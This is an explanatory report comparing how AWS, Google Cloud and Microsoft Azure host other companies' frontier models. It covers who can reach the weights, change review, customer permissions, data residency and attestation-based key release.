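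AWS says that all Bedrock models have zero operator access, yet its employees may read Fable 5 prompts that its classifiers flag. Both statements can be true if the employees read stored copies of the prompts and never access the machines that run the model. The promise of zero operator access might likewise not cover a stored copy of the weights.

### Who can change the software

An engineer who can't log in to a machine may still be able to change the software that runs on it. The serving software has to read the weights, so a few added lines of code could make it send them out, perhaps in small pieces over several weeks so that the traffic didn't stand out.

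If the change had passed AWS's approval process, it would carry a valid signature and Mantle would accept it. Attestation would not detect it either. Every legitimate update changes the measurements, so AWS has to keep revising the list of values it accepts, and the altered version's measurements would be on that list. Anyone who can approve and sign new serving software therefore has indirect power over the weights, even if they cannot open the files.

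According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, at least one other team member or stakeholder reviews each change to Nitro, and so does an engineer with long experience of EC2. Significant changes also get a security review from AWS's independent security team and from EC2's engineers. Nobody can skip the automated tests. Only the automated release system can use the signing key, and it logs each signature. New versions go out to a few locations at a time, and the system rolls back any release that behaves abnormally.

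Redford and Kuan concluded that these procedures would stop a malicious operator or Nitro developer from inserting unauthorised functions. They based this on interviews and design documents, and did not test the system. Their conclusion is still reasonable for one person openly breaking the rules. A developer who disguised a deliberate flaw as an ordinary mistake would be more likely to succeed, because reviewers often miss real mistakes.

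AWS has published much less about Mantle. Liguori says that only approved code runs on it, but not how many people must approve a change or who they are. Reviewing changes is probably harder for Mantle than for Nitro, because a hypervisor that does very little can stay small and change slowly, whereas serving software needs frequent changes for new models and faster chips. Some of Bedrock's inference code also comes from the model providers. A signature on that code means that AWS accepted it, but not necessarily that an AWS engineer read every line.

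Even so, stealing weights through an update is much harder than stealing them through a login. An engineer with a login could copy a model in minutes, while one who tampers with an update has to get it past colleagues and automated tests, and leaves behind the altered code, the reviewers' names and a record of the signature. AWS has reduced the number of people who could take the weights by removing the login, and has made it more likely that someone would notice a theft.

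These checks work against individual employees. They would do little if AWS's management, or a government with power over the company, ordered a version that copied the weights out, because the reviewers would be carrying out the order. Redford and Kuan say their findings give no assurance about later policy changes, whether AWS chooses to make them or is forced to. The provider would probably find out only if AWS told it.

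## How does Google Cloud host Claude, GPT and other partner models?

Google offers other companies' models in two forms on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. In the managed form, customers send requests to an API and don't manage the machines that run the model. Google offers Claude, GPT, Grok and Muse Wonder in this form. In the self-deployed form, a customer buys a licence and runs a partner's closed model inside the customer's own part of Google's cloud, but can't export the weights.

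The platform had more than 200 models at launch, Hodge reported for the trade site Reworked. Some of Google's documentation still uses the platform's old name, Vertex AI.

Amazon has explained whose account holds the weights on Bedrock and how it keeps its engineers off the machines that run the models. Google explains neither in its documentation on partner models, which deals mostly with who may use a model and what happens to prompts. Google may have equally good protections that it hasn't described, so the omission doesn't show that weights are less safe on Google Cloud.

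### The managed form

According to *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* (Larbi and Nardini, 2026), in the managed form Google provides the accelerators, adds more as demand grows, spreads requests among them and redirects traffic when a region runs short of capacity. As on Bedrock, customers never get a login to a machine that holds the weights.

Google also decides when to retire each model in the Google-managed version of Claude, and Anthropic warns that the dates can differ from those on its own service. A working copy could therefore stay on Google's machines after Anthropic stops offering the model on its own service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, is still on Google Cloud's list but not on Anthropic's list of the models Google serves, so one of the lists is probably out of date. Neither company says whether Google deletes the weights when it retires a model.

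Customers have less control over where newer Claude models run. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models have an address tied to a single region. For newer models, customers can choose the United States, the European Union or the whole world, and Google picks the region within that area. All Claude models from version 4.7 onwards have both an American and a European address, so Google must keep their weights on both continents. A European customer can keep its requests in Europe, but that doesn't limit where Google stores copies of the model.

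Google also hosts the more sensitive Mythos models. Anthropic lists Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as available to a limited group of customers through the Google-managed service.

### What a Claude request has to pass

Suppose a bank wants one of its analysts to use Claude Fable 5.2. The bank organizes its Google Cloud resources into projects, which are much like AWS accounts.

Someone at the bank first has to enable the model, which Google treats as a purchase. This requires the Consumer Procurement Entitlement Manager role, which lets anyone who has it enable partner models for the project. At the time of Claude 3, customers also had to fill in a form, which Google passed to Anthropic for approval, according to *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

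The bank's central administrators can overrule the project through organization policies, which apply across the whole company. If they restrict which Google services employees may use, they have to allow the purchasing service. They can also limit which models employees may use, or block the worldwide address so that requests stay in a chosen area.

The analyst then needs the "aiplatform.endpoints.predict" permission, which comes with the ordinary Agent Platform User role. The analyst's program proves its identity with a temporary token and names the model in the request's URL.

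The bank can use VPC Service Controls to put a network perimeter around its projects and restrict which requests may cross it. A token stolen from the analyst might then not work from a computer outside the perimeter. Larbi and Nardini present the perimeter as a way to stop data from leaking.

All these checks control who may use Claude, but they have almost no effect on who can get its weights. An administrator with every role at the bank could send Fable 5.2 as many requests as the bank's quota allowed, but would receive only text. A Google engineer with permission to read the stored weights wouldn't need any of the bank's roles. The bank's perimeter wouldn't stop that engineer, because the weights of a managed model aren't among the bank's resources.

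The bank also controls most of these settings and can loosen them, so Anthropic couldn't rely on them to protect its model. They still help against misuse. For instance, a low quota on a stolen login makes it harder for the thief to collect the many answers needed to train an imitation.

Anthropic can set its own conditions on how customers use Claude. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Google added a preview of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program in September 2026. The program lifts some default restrictions on four models, including Claude Opus 5, for organisations that do defensive security work. Verified organisations presumably use the same weights as other customers, with fewer restrictions.

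### Self-deployed models and the ban on exporting weights

A customer who wants a self-deployed model contacts Google's sales staff through the catalogue, buys a licence, chooses a machine and clicks a button to deploy the model. The customer pays for the model and the machine. Google Cloud's sample code uses a machine with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, each with 141 GB of memory. Their combined 1,128 GB is just enough for a model with a trillion one-byte weights.

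Google Cloud says that customers who self-deploy a model run it inside their own project and private network, with "full control over the deployment environment". It also says they cannot export the weights of a partner's model, though they can export those of some open models.

These two statements are hard to reconcile. A customer with full control of an ordinary rented machine could copy the weights from its disk or memory. Google doesn't explain in this documentation what prevents that.

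To stop customers from copying the weights, Google would have to run the machine itself and give the customer no login. The model would then be in the customer's project for billing and permissions, while Google kept control of the files. Google's deployment instructions fit this explanation, because the customer picks the hardware and names the model but never receives a file. The simplest explanation would be that the platform's export command is disabled for these models, but that would only prevent accidental exports, not copying by a customer who could log in to the machine. The ban could also rest partly on the licence, under which the partner could sue after a theft but not prevent one.

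Even without a login, a customer might be able to access the weights through the serving software. Google's sample code has a field for the container image, the package of software that loads the model and answers requests. If Google accepted an image written by the customer, that software could send the weights to the customer's storage. Google doesn't say whether it accepts only images that the partner has approved.

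That field is weak evidence, because Google seems to have adapted the sample from its instructions for open models. The code refers to the partner's closed model as an "OpenModel". It also specifies a dedicated endpoint (an address reserved for one customer's model), although Google says elsewhere that self-deployed partner models work only with shared endpoints.

Neighbouring software can still put a model at risk. In 2024, security researchers described a flaw in Vertex AI that let a malicious model copy other models in the same project.

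Google sells a product, Confidential Space, that could enforce the ban. Google Cloud describes it as a trusted execution environment that customers can use to share proprietary models while protecting them from everyone involved. In principle, a partner could release its weights only to approved software in such an environment, so the customer could use the model without being able to read the weights. Google doesn't mention Confidential Space in its instructions for self-deployed partner models.

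The ban also covers only the customer. Even if it works perfectly, it says nothing about whether Google's own staff can read the weights.

### Google's controls on its own staff and code

Google has long had general controls on the people who run its services. The best known is Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the internal system that assigns programs to Google's machines, and Binary Authorization checks where a program came from before Borg starts it.

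A Google engineer who wanted to make the software that serves Claude secretly send out the weights would first need a colleague to approve the change, because Google requires review by someone other than the author. Google's build system would then produce the program from the reviewed source code and attach a signed record of how it was made. When someone asked Borg to run the program, Binary Authorization would check that record against the rules for the service. If the engineer had skipped the review and built the altered program on a laptop, it would have no valid record, and Borg could refuse to start it.

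Google said in 2021 that it had used this system for more than eight years and required it for all its production workloads. Its engineers have also described a wider effort to stop people from changing live systems by hand. Staff make changes through automated tools that check each one first, with a logged exception for emergencies. Google's Titan security chips check each machine's startup software.

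These controls make it much harder for one engineer to tamper with a service unnoticed, though, as at Amazon, a well-disguised flaw could still pass review. Binary Authorization also checks only programs, so an engineer with permission to open the stored weights directly could do so however carefully Google had reviewed the serving software. That risk depends on which people and programs can read the files, and Google hasn't published that list for any partner's model.

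How far this applies to Claude depends partly on how Google runs it. If Claude runs directly on Borg, Binary Authorization should check the serving program. If it runs inside virtual machines, Borg might check only the software that creates and manages those machines, and Google would need another way to control what runs inside them. Google doesn't say which arrangement it uses.

Google may also run some inference software from Anthropic, as AWS does on Bedrock. If Anthropic supplied finished programs without their source code, Google's engineers couldn't review them the way they review their own code.

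Binary Authorization very probably covers the serving code that Google writes for Claude, given the 2021 statement. It would be odd for Google to exempt a major commercial service from a rule it applies to everything else. But this is an inference from a general policy, and it concerns the software that handles the weights, not who can read them in storage.

Google's general promises about customer data may apply more clearly to the Anthropic-managed version of Claude. Anthropic runs that version on Google's machines as a customer, so its weights should count as customer data. The promises include Access Approval, which lets customers approve or refuse some kinds of access by Google's staff. In the Google-managed version, Google runs the service and the weights are part of its own system, so it is less clear that the same promises apply. Google's standard terms might therefore protect the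 copy that Anthropic runs better than the copy that Google runs, although the two companies may have privately agreed on stricter terms.

### What Google says about prompts and about weights

Google is much more specific about prompts. It promises not to share them with third parties and says it processes customers' data only on their instructions. Anthropic likewise names Google as the data processor for the Google-managed version of Claude. Google stores data in the region or group of regions the customer chooses, though it may process it elsewhere.

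Since October 2026, customers have been able to have Google Cloud log the model, region, length, speed and any error for every Claude request. Google says these logs never contain the prompt or the answer. Customers who want to keep the full text have to turn on a different logging service. Anthropic recommends that customers keep at least 30 days of logs to help them investigate misuse.

When Google launched the Anthropic-managed version, *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) described the older Google-managed version as "in-boundary". Google Cloud uses the term for the processing of customers' data, not for isolation of the model. Switching between the versions changes who handles the prompts, but the model stays in Google's data centres.

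Google says almost nothing about partners' weights in the same documentation, apart from the ban on exporting self-deployed models. It doesn't say who holds the encryption keys, how many employees can access the weights or whether providers can check what is running.

It also doesn't describe anything like Bedrock's separate account for each provider. The words "publishers/anthropic" in the web address for a Claude request only identify whose model the customer wants. They don't show that Google keeps Anthropic's weights apart from xAI's, or that the engineers who maintain Grok can't open Claude's files.

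Google could have strong separation without separate accounts. Amazon built Bedrock from the same kind of accounts it rents to customers, so it can describe the separation in terms they already know. Google's internal services can give each program its own identity and permissions, and a rule that only Claude's serving program may read Claude's weights would provide much the same separation.

Google is also less explicit than AWS about whether the model provider can access the machines that run its model. It promises only that third parties don't receive the prompts. Anthropic's engineers probably can't log in to the machines that run the Google-managed version, because that access would make the promise hard to keep.

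### GPT models on Google Cloud

*Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models started on Google Cloud as a private preview. Google first offered three models to selected business customers. Its list of partner models now includes six GPT models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, all still marked as previews.

Neither Google nor OpenAI has said who runs the service from day to day, as Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) points out. Some signs suggest that Google does. It lists the GPT models as managed partner models alongside the Google-managed version of Claude. Its promise not to share prompts with third parties also covers partner models in general. If OpenAI's staff ran the serving machines, Google would need either an exception to that promise or a way to keep them from reading prompts.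 OpenAI also says that Google's data governance and infrastructure will support the models. None of this is conclusive, especially since the preview's terms may change before general release.

Google has said a little more about the machines that run GPT than about those that run Claude. According to Digital Matters, the GPT models run on "dedicated" Google Cloud infrastructure behind isolated gateways, which receive incoming requests. This is the closest Google comes to describing something like Bedrock's separate accounts. But "dedicated" could mean that the machines run only OpenAI's models, or that each customer gets its own machines. Isolated gateways would help keep one group's traffic away from another's, but they wouldn't stop an administrator who already had access to the machines behind them.

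Google also listed Confidential Compute, its name for trusted execution environments, as "coming soon" for the GPT models. It listed this alongside an option to keep no customer data, so the main purpose may be to protect prompts. But hardware that hid prompts from Google's staff could also hide OpenAI's weights from them, since both are in the same memory.

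## Who runs Claude and other non-OpenAI models on Azure?

Anthropic runs Claude on Azure. Microsoft runs Grok there, and probably most of the other closed models. Microsoft's contracts and catalogue show who runs most of the models in Foundry, whereas Google doesn't say who operates Grok or GPT on its cloud.

### How Microsoft divides its catalogue

Microsoft divides Foundry's more than 1,900 models into "models sold directly by Azure" and "models from partners and community". It hosts, sells and supports the first group under its own contract terms. In the second group, which is far larger, the developers set the licence terms and prices, and Microsoft classes the models as "Non-Microsoft Products".

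Microsoft directly sells all of OpenAI's models on Azure, as well as Grok. Its catalogue entry for one of xAI's models, *grok-4.6*, describes directly sold models as "managed by Microsoft" with "no third-party dependencies". Microsoft also says that these models run in its own Azure environment, that they don't connect to any service their developers operate, and that the developers can't see prompts or answers. xAI has therefore given Microsoft's engineers a copy of Grok's weights to run, much as it has done with Amazon for Bedrock.

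The French developer Mistral has models in both groups. In spring 2026 Microsoft sold Mistral Large 3 directly, while Mistral Medium and the coding model Codestral were partner models. Mistral has published the weights of Large 3, so Microsoft doesn't need to keep them secret. Microsoft also directly sold FLUX.2 pro, a closed image generator from Black Forest Labs.

When customers use an ordinary partner model through an API, Microsoft hosts it and acts as the data processor, the legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. So although Mistral sells Mistral Medium, Microsoft presumably holds the weights and runs the model. Claude is an exception.

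Some models can also run on dedicated virtual machines that count against the customer's own Azure quota. Most are open models, so copying isn't a concern. But in its spring list, Microsoft also offered this option for Cohere's Rerank 4, a closed model that sorts search results. As with Google's self-deployed models, a customer might copy the weights from the machine, and Microsoft's overview of the option doesn't explain what would prevent this.

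Microsoft forbids customers who use the Mistral models it sells from attempting "model extraction or stealing attacks", and its terms for Black Forest Labs models state that Black Forest Labs owns the weights. The Mistral terms also ban customers from testing the products for vulnerabilities, so a customer who wanted to check the isolation would need permission. These rules bind customers. Any promises Microsoft has made to the developers about its own staff are presumably in unpublished agreements.

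### Claude's two hosting options

In early 2025 Microsoft said that its AI platform was "100% hosted by Microsoft on its own servers", with no connection to model providers while the models ran. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic announced a partnership in November 2025. Microsoft's earlier description stopped being true when Foundry added Claude, which was at first available only as a preview running on Anthropic's infrastructure.

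Claude became generally available in June 2026 with a second option, "Hosted on Azure", while the earlier arrangement continued as "Hosted on Anthropic". According to Tech Wire Asia (2026), with "Hosted on Azure", Azure's infrastructure receives the request, runs the API services and does the GPU computation. With "Hosted on Anthropic", Anthropic's infrastructure processes the prompts and answers, possibly outside Azure. In both cases Anthropic sells and operates the model and is the data processor. Microsoft says Anthropic is also responsible for the service-level agreement, the contractual promise about how reliably the service works.

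A bank's request to an Azure-hosted Claude model therefore passes through both companies' systems. The bank logs in with its Azure credentials and sends the request to an Azure web address, and Anthropic's service produces the answer. The response includes one tracking number from Azure's API system and another from Anthropic. Anthropic asks customers to quote both when they report a problem, so that each company's support team can find the request.

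Customers choose the host through a menu labelled "Model version", and the default is Azure if the model offers it. For example, Microsoft says in its entry for Claude Opus 5 that version 2 is the one hosted on Azure. A company can switch between the two options without changing the web address or login it uses, so nobody can tell from the address alone whose machines hold the model.

By November 2026, Azure hosted seven Claude models for customers, all from the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku families. Every Fable and Mythos model in Foundry ran only on Anthropic's infrastructure. At least for this service, Microsoft does not host the weights of Anthropic's most capable models, although Amazon and Google both host them.

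Anthropic said in June that it aimed eventually to offer the same models and features under both options. It hasn't said why Fable is still missing. A GPU shortage is one plausible reason, since customers complained that summer about having to request capacity through a form. A general distrust of cloud hosts seems less likely, since two other hosts already have the weights.

"Anthropic infrastructure" can include machines that Anthropic rents. The company rents machines from Amazon, for example, for services it operates itself, so a model that isn't on Azure may still be in another cloud company's data centre.

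### What Microsoft's staff could reach

On Bedrock, AWS keeps Anthropic's employees out of the account that holds the model. On Azure, Anthropic's employees operate the service and have whatever access Anthropic's own rules allow. Isolation on Azure therefore has to keep Microsoft out.

Microsoft's engineers maintain the servers, the network and probably the hypervisor that Claude runs on, but they don't administer the software that runs Claude. They could use this access to read the weights unless the hardware prevents it.

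Neither company's launch announcement nor Anthropic's current customer guide states whether Microsoft's staff can access the machines that hold Claude. The guide also doesn't identify who holds the encryption key. Microsoft doesn't say whether Claude uses the protections against the host that its NVIDIA GPUs can provide.

Azure has general safeguards that may apply, including security chips in its servers and Customer Lockbox, which lets customers approve some kinds of access by Microsoft's engineers. Anthropic could also keep the decryption key itself, which it is freer to do on Azure than on Bedrock because it controls the serving software.

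Microsoft discloses more about the people who read prompts. For models it sells directly, such as Grok, employees who review suspected abuse must use specially secured workstations, get a manager's approval each time and look up individual requests by number. Reviewers for models deployed in the European Economic Area are located there. The same document has no equivalent rules for engineers who might be able to reach Grok's weights.

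### European customers' objections

The launch disappointed many European customers, though their complaints were about where prompts were processed, not about model weights. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* collected reactions from LinkedIn and Reddit. The most popular question on LinkedIn was whether all processing could take place within the EU. It couldn't, because customers could choose only the United States or the whole world.

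A Reddit user who works with a large Dutch bank wrote that, for this reason, the bank doesn't allow the use of Anthropic's models through Foundry. Another user had a Claude deployment in Sweden, but its deployment type allowed the computation to happen anywhere. Microsoft's catalogue could easily mislead European customers, because Microsoft promises "full Azure data residency" for the Azure-hosted version of Opus 5 but lists only the global and American options.

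Other customers objected to Anthropic operating Claude. One commenter expected Anthropic's role to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise" and said companies found OpenAI's models much easier to approve, because Microsoft runs those itself and offers a European zone. A German company that already trusts Microsoft with its data would also have to assess Anthropic.

InfoQ also raised the CLOUD Act, but that is a weaker reason to prefer GPT on Azure, because Microsoft is an American company too. The headline's claim that European enterprises "cannot deploy" Claude goes beyond the article's evidence, which consists of individual comments. A European company without strict rules on location could use the global option.

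Anthropic says in its current guide that with Azure hosting, text flagged for review stays in Azure, and that only operational data without prompts or answers, such as safety scores and billing records, goes to its own systems. InfoQ had reported that flagged text could leave Azure.

The companies have only partly addressed the complaint about location. Microsoft points to zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't keep prompts or answers after completing a request. This limits what anyone could read later, but not where the model runs. InfoQ found that Anthropic had listed Foundry in Europe as "Coming 2026", yet in November its guide still offered only the global and American options. When a customer asked on Microsoft's Q&A forum in April when European hosting would be available, a volunteer moderator suggested opening a support ticket and explained how to switch to Bedrock or Google's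 Vertex AI.

A European zone would reassure these customers about their prompts but would not protect the weights. Anthropic would have to keep working copies of the weights in Europe permanently, and each extra site can add machines and staff to secure.

### Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock

Amazon's two Claude products allow a closer comparison of hosting run by the model provider with hosting run by the cloud company, because the cloud company, and often the model, is the same in both. At launch, Claude Platform on AWS processed data outside AWS's boundary, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* recommended Bedrock to companies with strict rules about data location.

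The arrangement has since changed. Customers divide their work on the platform into workspaces. For any workspace created on or after 18 September 2026, Anthropic runs the model and stores the customer's content on AWS infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. It may process requests from older workspaces elsewhere. For newer workspaces, the product now resembles Claude hosted on Azure, because Anthropic operates the model on a cloud company's machines. A request can leave AWS's security boundary, which marks what AWS takes responsibility for, while staying in Amazon's data centres.

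AWS calls Claude Platform on AWS a third-party offering and excludes it from its compliance programmes, certifications and audit reports. Customers are "solely responsible" for checking that it meets their legal requirements. Outside assessors carry out SOC and ISO audits of Bedrock, and the American government has approved it for sensitive civilian work (FedRAMP High) and military work (IL4 and IL5). AWS also lists Bedrock as eligible for use under HIPAA, the American law on health data. Anthropic's HIPAA programme doesn't cover Claude Platform on AWS, so an American hospital that wanted to send patient records to Claude through Amazon would have to use Bedrock.

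AWS's audits probably cover the machines themselves. If Anthropic rents ordinary Nitro servers, AWS's reports on those servers should apply to Anthropic as they do to any other renter. The reports wouldn't cover the software that Anthropic runs there or the employees who administer it.

The table compares the arrangements as of November 2026. The entries on staff are inferred from who runs the software and who owns the hardware. They don't account for technical measures, such as Nitro, that may block access for some of those staff.

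| Service | Operator | Data processor for prompts | Whose staff might reach the weights | Audits and approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | SOC, ISO, FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, and AWS where it owns the machines | Outside AWS's programmes |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and Microsoft | Not stated in Anthropic's guide |
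| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and any company it rents machines from | Not stated in Anthropic's guide |
| Grok on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Azure's compliance programmes |

AWS lists both Anthropic and itself as data processors for Claude Platform on AWS in its comparison. According to Anthropic's more recent description, Anthropic processes prompts and answers, and AWS processes billing and identity data.

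### The case for each arrangement

The best security argument for provider-operated hosting is that it gives fewer additional people a chance to steal the weights. Some Anthropic employees already need access to the company's own copies of Claude. When Anthropic runs another copy on Azure, the only people added are Microsoft's infrastructure staff. A copy on Bedrock adds both Amazon's infrastructure staff and the team that runs Bedrock.

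Keeping Anthropic's staff out of the Bedrock copy doesn't protect the weights from an Anthropic engineer who could steal them from the company's internal systems. It is more useful against someone who can't reach the internal copy but could have used a stolen support login to get into Bedrock.

Operating the service also gives the provider direct control over it. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had to ask AWS to turn off the Bedrock version. On a service it operates, Anthropic could turn the model off itself, or fix a security flaw without first delivering new software to the host. The host would still control the power and network, so it could cut the service off, but it couldn't easily keep the service running against the provider's wishes.

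Faster updates are a selling point of Claude Platform on AWS, where new models and features usually arrive on the same day as on Anthropic's own service. Bedrock follows a separate schedule. But a service run by the model's provider doesn't always get updates this quickly. Months after launch, the Azure-hosted version of Claude still lacked Fable and several features, including code execution and file storage, even though Anthropic operated it.

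Cloud-operated hosting appeals to customers who want someone other than the model's developer to handle their data. It also lets a company that has already approved AWS or Microsoft avoid assessing another data processor. These advantages are smaller when the host has to give the developer access to prompts, as AWS briefly said it would for Fable 5.

The cloud host may also be better at keeping its own engineers out. AWS has described in some detail how it removed logins from the machines that run Bedrock. Anthropic's guides to its services on Azure and AWS don't say how many operators it has or whether they can log in to the serving machines. A small staff with unrestricted logins could be a greater danger than a larger one with no logins. Anthropic could build a similar system without logins on rented machines, and may already have done so.

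When a model's provider runs the service itself, the host's promises may even cover the weights more clearly. AWS promises by contract that its staff can't copy customers' content from Nitro machines. That should cover any Nitro machines Anthropic rents for Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic is clearly the customer. Microsoft and Anthropic make no comparable promise about the weights on Azure in their public material on Claude in Foundry.

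Which of these services a customer chooses has little effect on where the weights are. Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock run on separate pools of machines, so Amazon's data centres probably hold working copies of the same Claude models for each service. A bank that chooses Bedrock keeps its prompts away from Anthropic's operators, but the copies that Anthropic runs for other customers stay in place.

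## How does a server prove what it is running before it gets the weights?

The key management service can withhold the key to the weights until a server proves which software it has started. The proof comes from measured boot, in which each piece of start-up software records a hash of the next piece before running it.

A hash is a fixed-length number that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good formula nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

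### From the first instruction to the serving program

No earlier code can check the first code that runs, so designers put it where nobody can change it. In Google's servers, it is a small program in the read-only memory of Titan, a security chip that Google designs. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip*, when the server gets power, Titan holds the main processor in reset while this program tests the chip's memory and checks the signature on Titan's firmware. That firmware then reads the server's boot firmware and checks its signature too. Titan lets the main processor run its first instruction only after these checks.

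From there, each layer measures the next before giving it control. The boot firmware measures the boot loader, which finds and starts the operating system. The boot loader measures the core of the operating system or the hypervisor, which measures the programs above it. On a machine that hosts a model, the last of these would be the serving program, which needs the key to the weights.

A malicious program can still run after it is measured, but it can't erase the record of that measurement, which was complete before the program started.

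The record sits in a register, a small protected store in the security hardware. Software can't write a value of its choice there. It can only "extend" the register, using a formula that Google's *Remote attestation overview* gives in this form:

new value = hash(old value ∥ hash(component))

The symbol ∥ means writing one number directly after the other. Each new value therefore depends on every component so far and on their order.

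In a toy version with two-digit hashes, the hash of a four-digit number is its remainder when divided by 97. The register starts at 00, and the approved firmware, operating system and serving program have the hashes 21, 58 and 34. On a second machine, someone has added a login program to the operating system, which changes the operating system's hash from 58 to 59.

| Component measured | Approved machine | Altered machine |
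|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 0021 gives 21 | 0021 gives 21 |
| Operating system | 2158 gives 24 | 2159 gives 25 |
| Serving program | 2434 gives 09 | 2534 gives 12 |

The key service receives 12 instead of the expected 09, so it does not release the key. The serving program is identical on both machines, but the change to the operating system still changes the final value. Loading the three approved components with the operating system last would also fail, because the final value would be 58.

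The toy formula is easy to cheat. An attacker could return the altered machine's register to 09 by swapping in a serving program with the hash 31, and about one program in a hundred would work. SHA-384, a real hash function that several of these systems use, has about 10<sup>115</sup> possible values, so finding a match by trial and error is infeasible.

This sensitivity also causes problems for honest operators, because a routine update changes the final value just as an attack does. Servers therefore log everything they measure. A verifier, the system that checks the evidence, can repeat the calculation from the log, confirm that the result matches the value in the register, and then judge each component separately.

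Measured boot covers only what the machine loads and measures. If an attacker later exploits a bug in the serving program, the register doesn't change.

### How a machine gets the key

AWS documents how key release works for customers who rent EC2 machines. Suppose a start-up keeps its own model's weights on EC2, encrypted under a key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, the start-up first builds a machine image designed for attestation and records the measurements that image should produce.

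When a machine starts from that image, NitroTPM records the actual measurements. AWS's *NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances* describes it as a virtual device that follows the standard for Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), a common type of security chip. The Nitro hypervisor signs an attestation document that lists the register values, and the machine sends this document to KMS with its request to decrypt.

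KMS compares the values with those in the key's policy. If they match, it encrypts its reply with a public key from the document, so only the holder of the matching private key can read it. In AWS's sample policy, the machine must have a particular role as well as a matching document.

The start-up can approve either a specific version of the software or whoever signs it. For a specific version, the policy checks two registers, PCR4 and PCR12, which cover the boot program and the instructions passed to it. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that the boot program contains hashes of the code it may load, so the program's own hash also identifies that code. With this option, the start-up has to change the policy with every software update.

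To approve a signer, the policy checks PCR7, which records whose signature the machine requires on its boot software. The policy keeps working after software updates, but anyone who can sign with the approved certificate can get new software accepted. Old images with known flaws also keep passing until the start-up replaces the certificate. Approving exact software takes more work but is safer for something as valuable as frontier weights.

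AWS hasn't said whether Bedrock uses key release for hosted models.

Google uses measured boot to control which of its servers may do any work. It encrypts each server's network identity so that the server can use it only after booting the approved software. A server with the wrong operating system therefore can't prove its identity to Google's other machines. When researchers find a flaw in one version, Google issues new identities tied to the corrected version and revokes the old ones, which shuts out every server that hasn't updated.

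Google also checks a machine just before giving it work, according to Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*. The verifier sends a random number that the machine's security chips must include in their signed replies, so the machine can't reuse an old report. Google says most failures come from faulty software releases. These checks apply to production machines in general, so they probably cover the servers that run the Google-managed version of Claude. If so, a server that failed would not receive the weights.

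### The chips, and who vouches for them

Each Titan chip generates a secret in the factory, during an automated process in a room with no people, and burns it permanently into its own circuits. Google stores the matching public key in a registry so that it can later recognise the chip as genuine.

At Amazon, the Nitro Controller and Security Chip check the physical server, and NitroTPM measures the software a renter starts on it.

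Microsoft's chip, Cerberus, compares the firmware of a server and its peripherals with a list of authorised versions. The results go to the Host Attestation Service, which determines whether the server may join Azure. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* says the service also relies on a TPM with firmware from another company. The service checks that nobody has enabled debugging at start-up, which matters for weights because a debugger can read memory.

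A chip can also be lost or replaced before it reaches the data centre. Microsoft has suppliers record each security chip's identity in a tamper-evident ledger during manufacture. It checks those identities when the equipment arrives and periodically once the server is in use, so it should notice if someone swaps a motherboard.

Titan and Cerberus can be separate chips on the circuit board, and an attacker with physical access might attach a device to the wires between the chip and the processor. Caliptra is a root of trust that manufacturers build into the processor, which makes this attack much harder. According to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022, and they publish the whole design.

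CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification allows two signatures on firmware, one from the chip's manufacturer and one from its owner, so a cloud host could block an update that the manufacturer signed but the host didn't approve. Caliptra also measures settings, including debugging modes that would let an operator read unencrypted data. Outsiders can look for mistakes in an open design, but they can't use it to confirm that a factory built a particular chip correctly. The specification does not cover attacks in which someone opens the chip's package.

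The accelerators need their own checks because they hold most of the readable weights. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs contain a root of trust that starts from read-only memory and verifies the next piece of firmware, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. NVIDIA can identify each GPU by its certificates. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows that a GPU's attestation report covers its driver and start-up firmware.

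Google says that Caliptra helps establish trust in the firmware of TPUs, the AI chips it designs, but doesn't say which TPU generations contain Caliptra. The registers that AWS recommends for its key policies don't cover an accelerator's firmware, so a company that rents Trainium machines has to rely on AWS's own checks of that firmware.

| Component | Designer | Who vouches for it | What it measures or checks |
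|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | Google | Google, through its signatures and chip registry | Boot firmware and later start-up software |
| Nitro Controller and Security Chip | Amazon | Amazon | Nitro's software and the main board's firmware |
| NitroTPM | Amazon (virtual device) | The Nitro hypervisor, under an Amazon root certificate | One virtual machine's boot software and settings |
| Cerberus | Microsoft | Microsoft's certificate authority | Firmware of the server and its peripherals |
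| Caliptra | AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA | The chip's manufacturer, and its owner for updates | Firmware and settings of the chip that contains it |
| Root of trust in NVIDIA GPUs | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | GPU firmware, with the driver also in the GPU's report |

### Who sets and checks the approved values

The register values in an attestation are useful only once someone has published the values that acceptable software should produce and someone has compared the two. If the cloud host does both, the model provider still has to trust the host.

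An update to Bedrock's software that AWS had approved would pass attestation even if it copied out Claude's weights.

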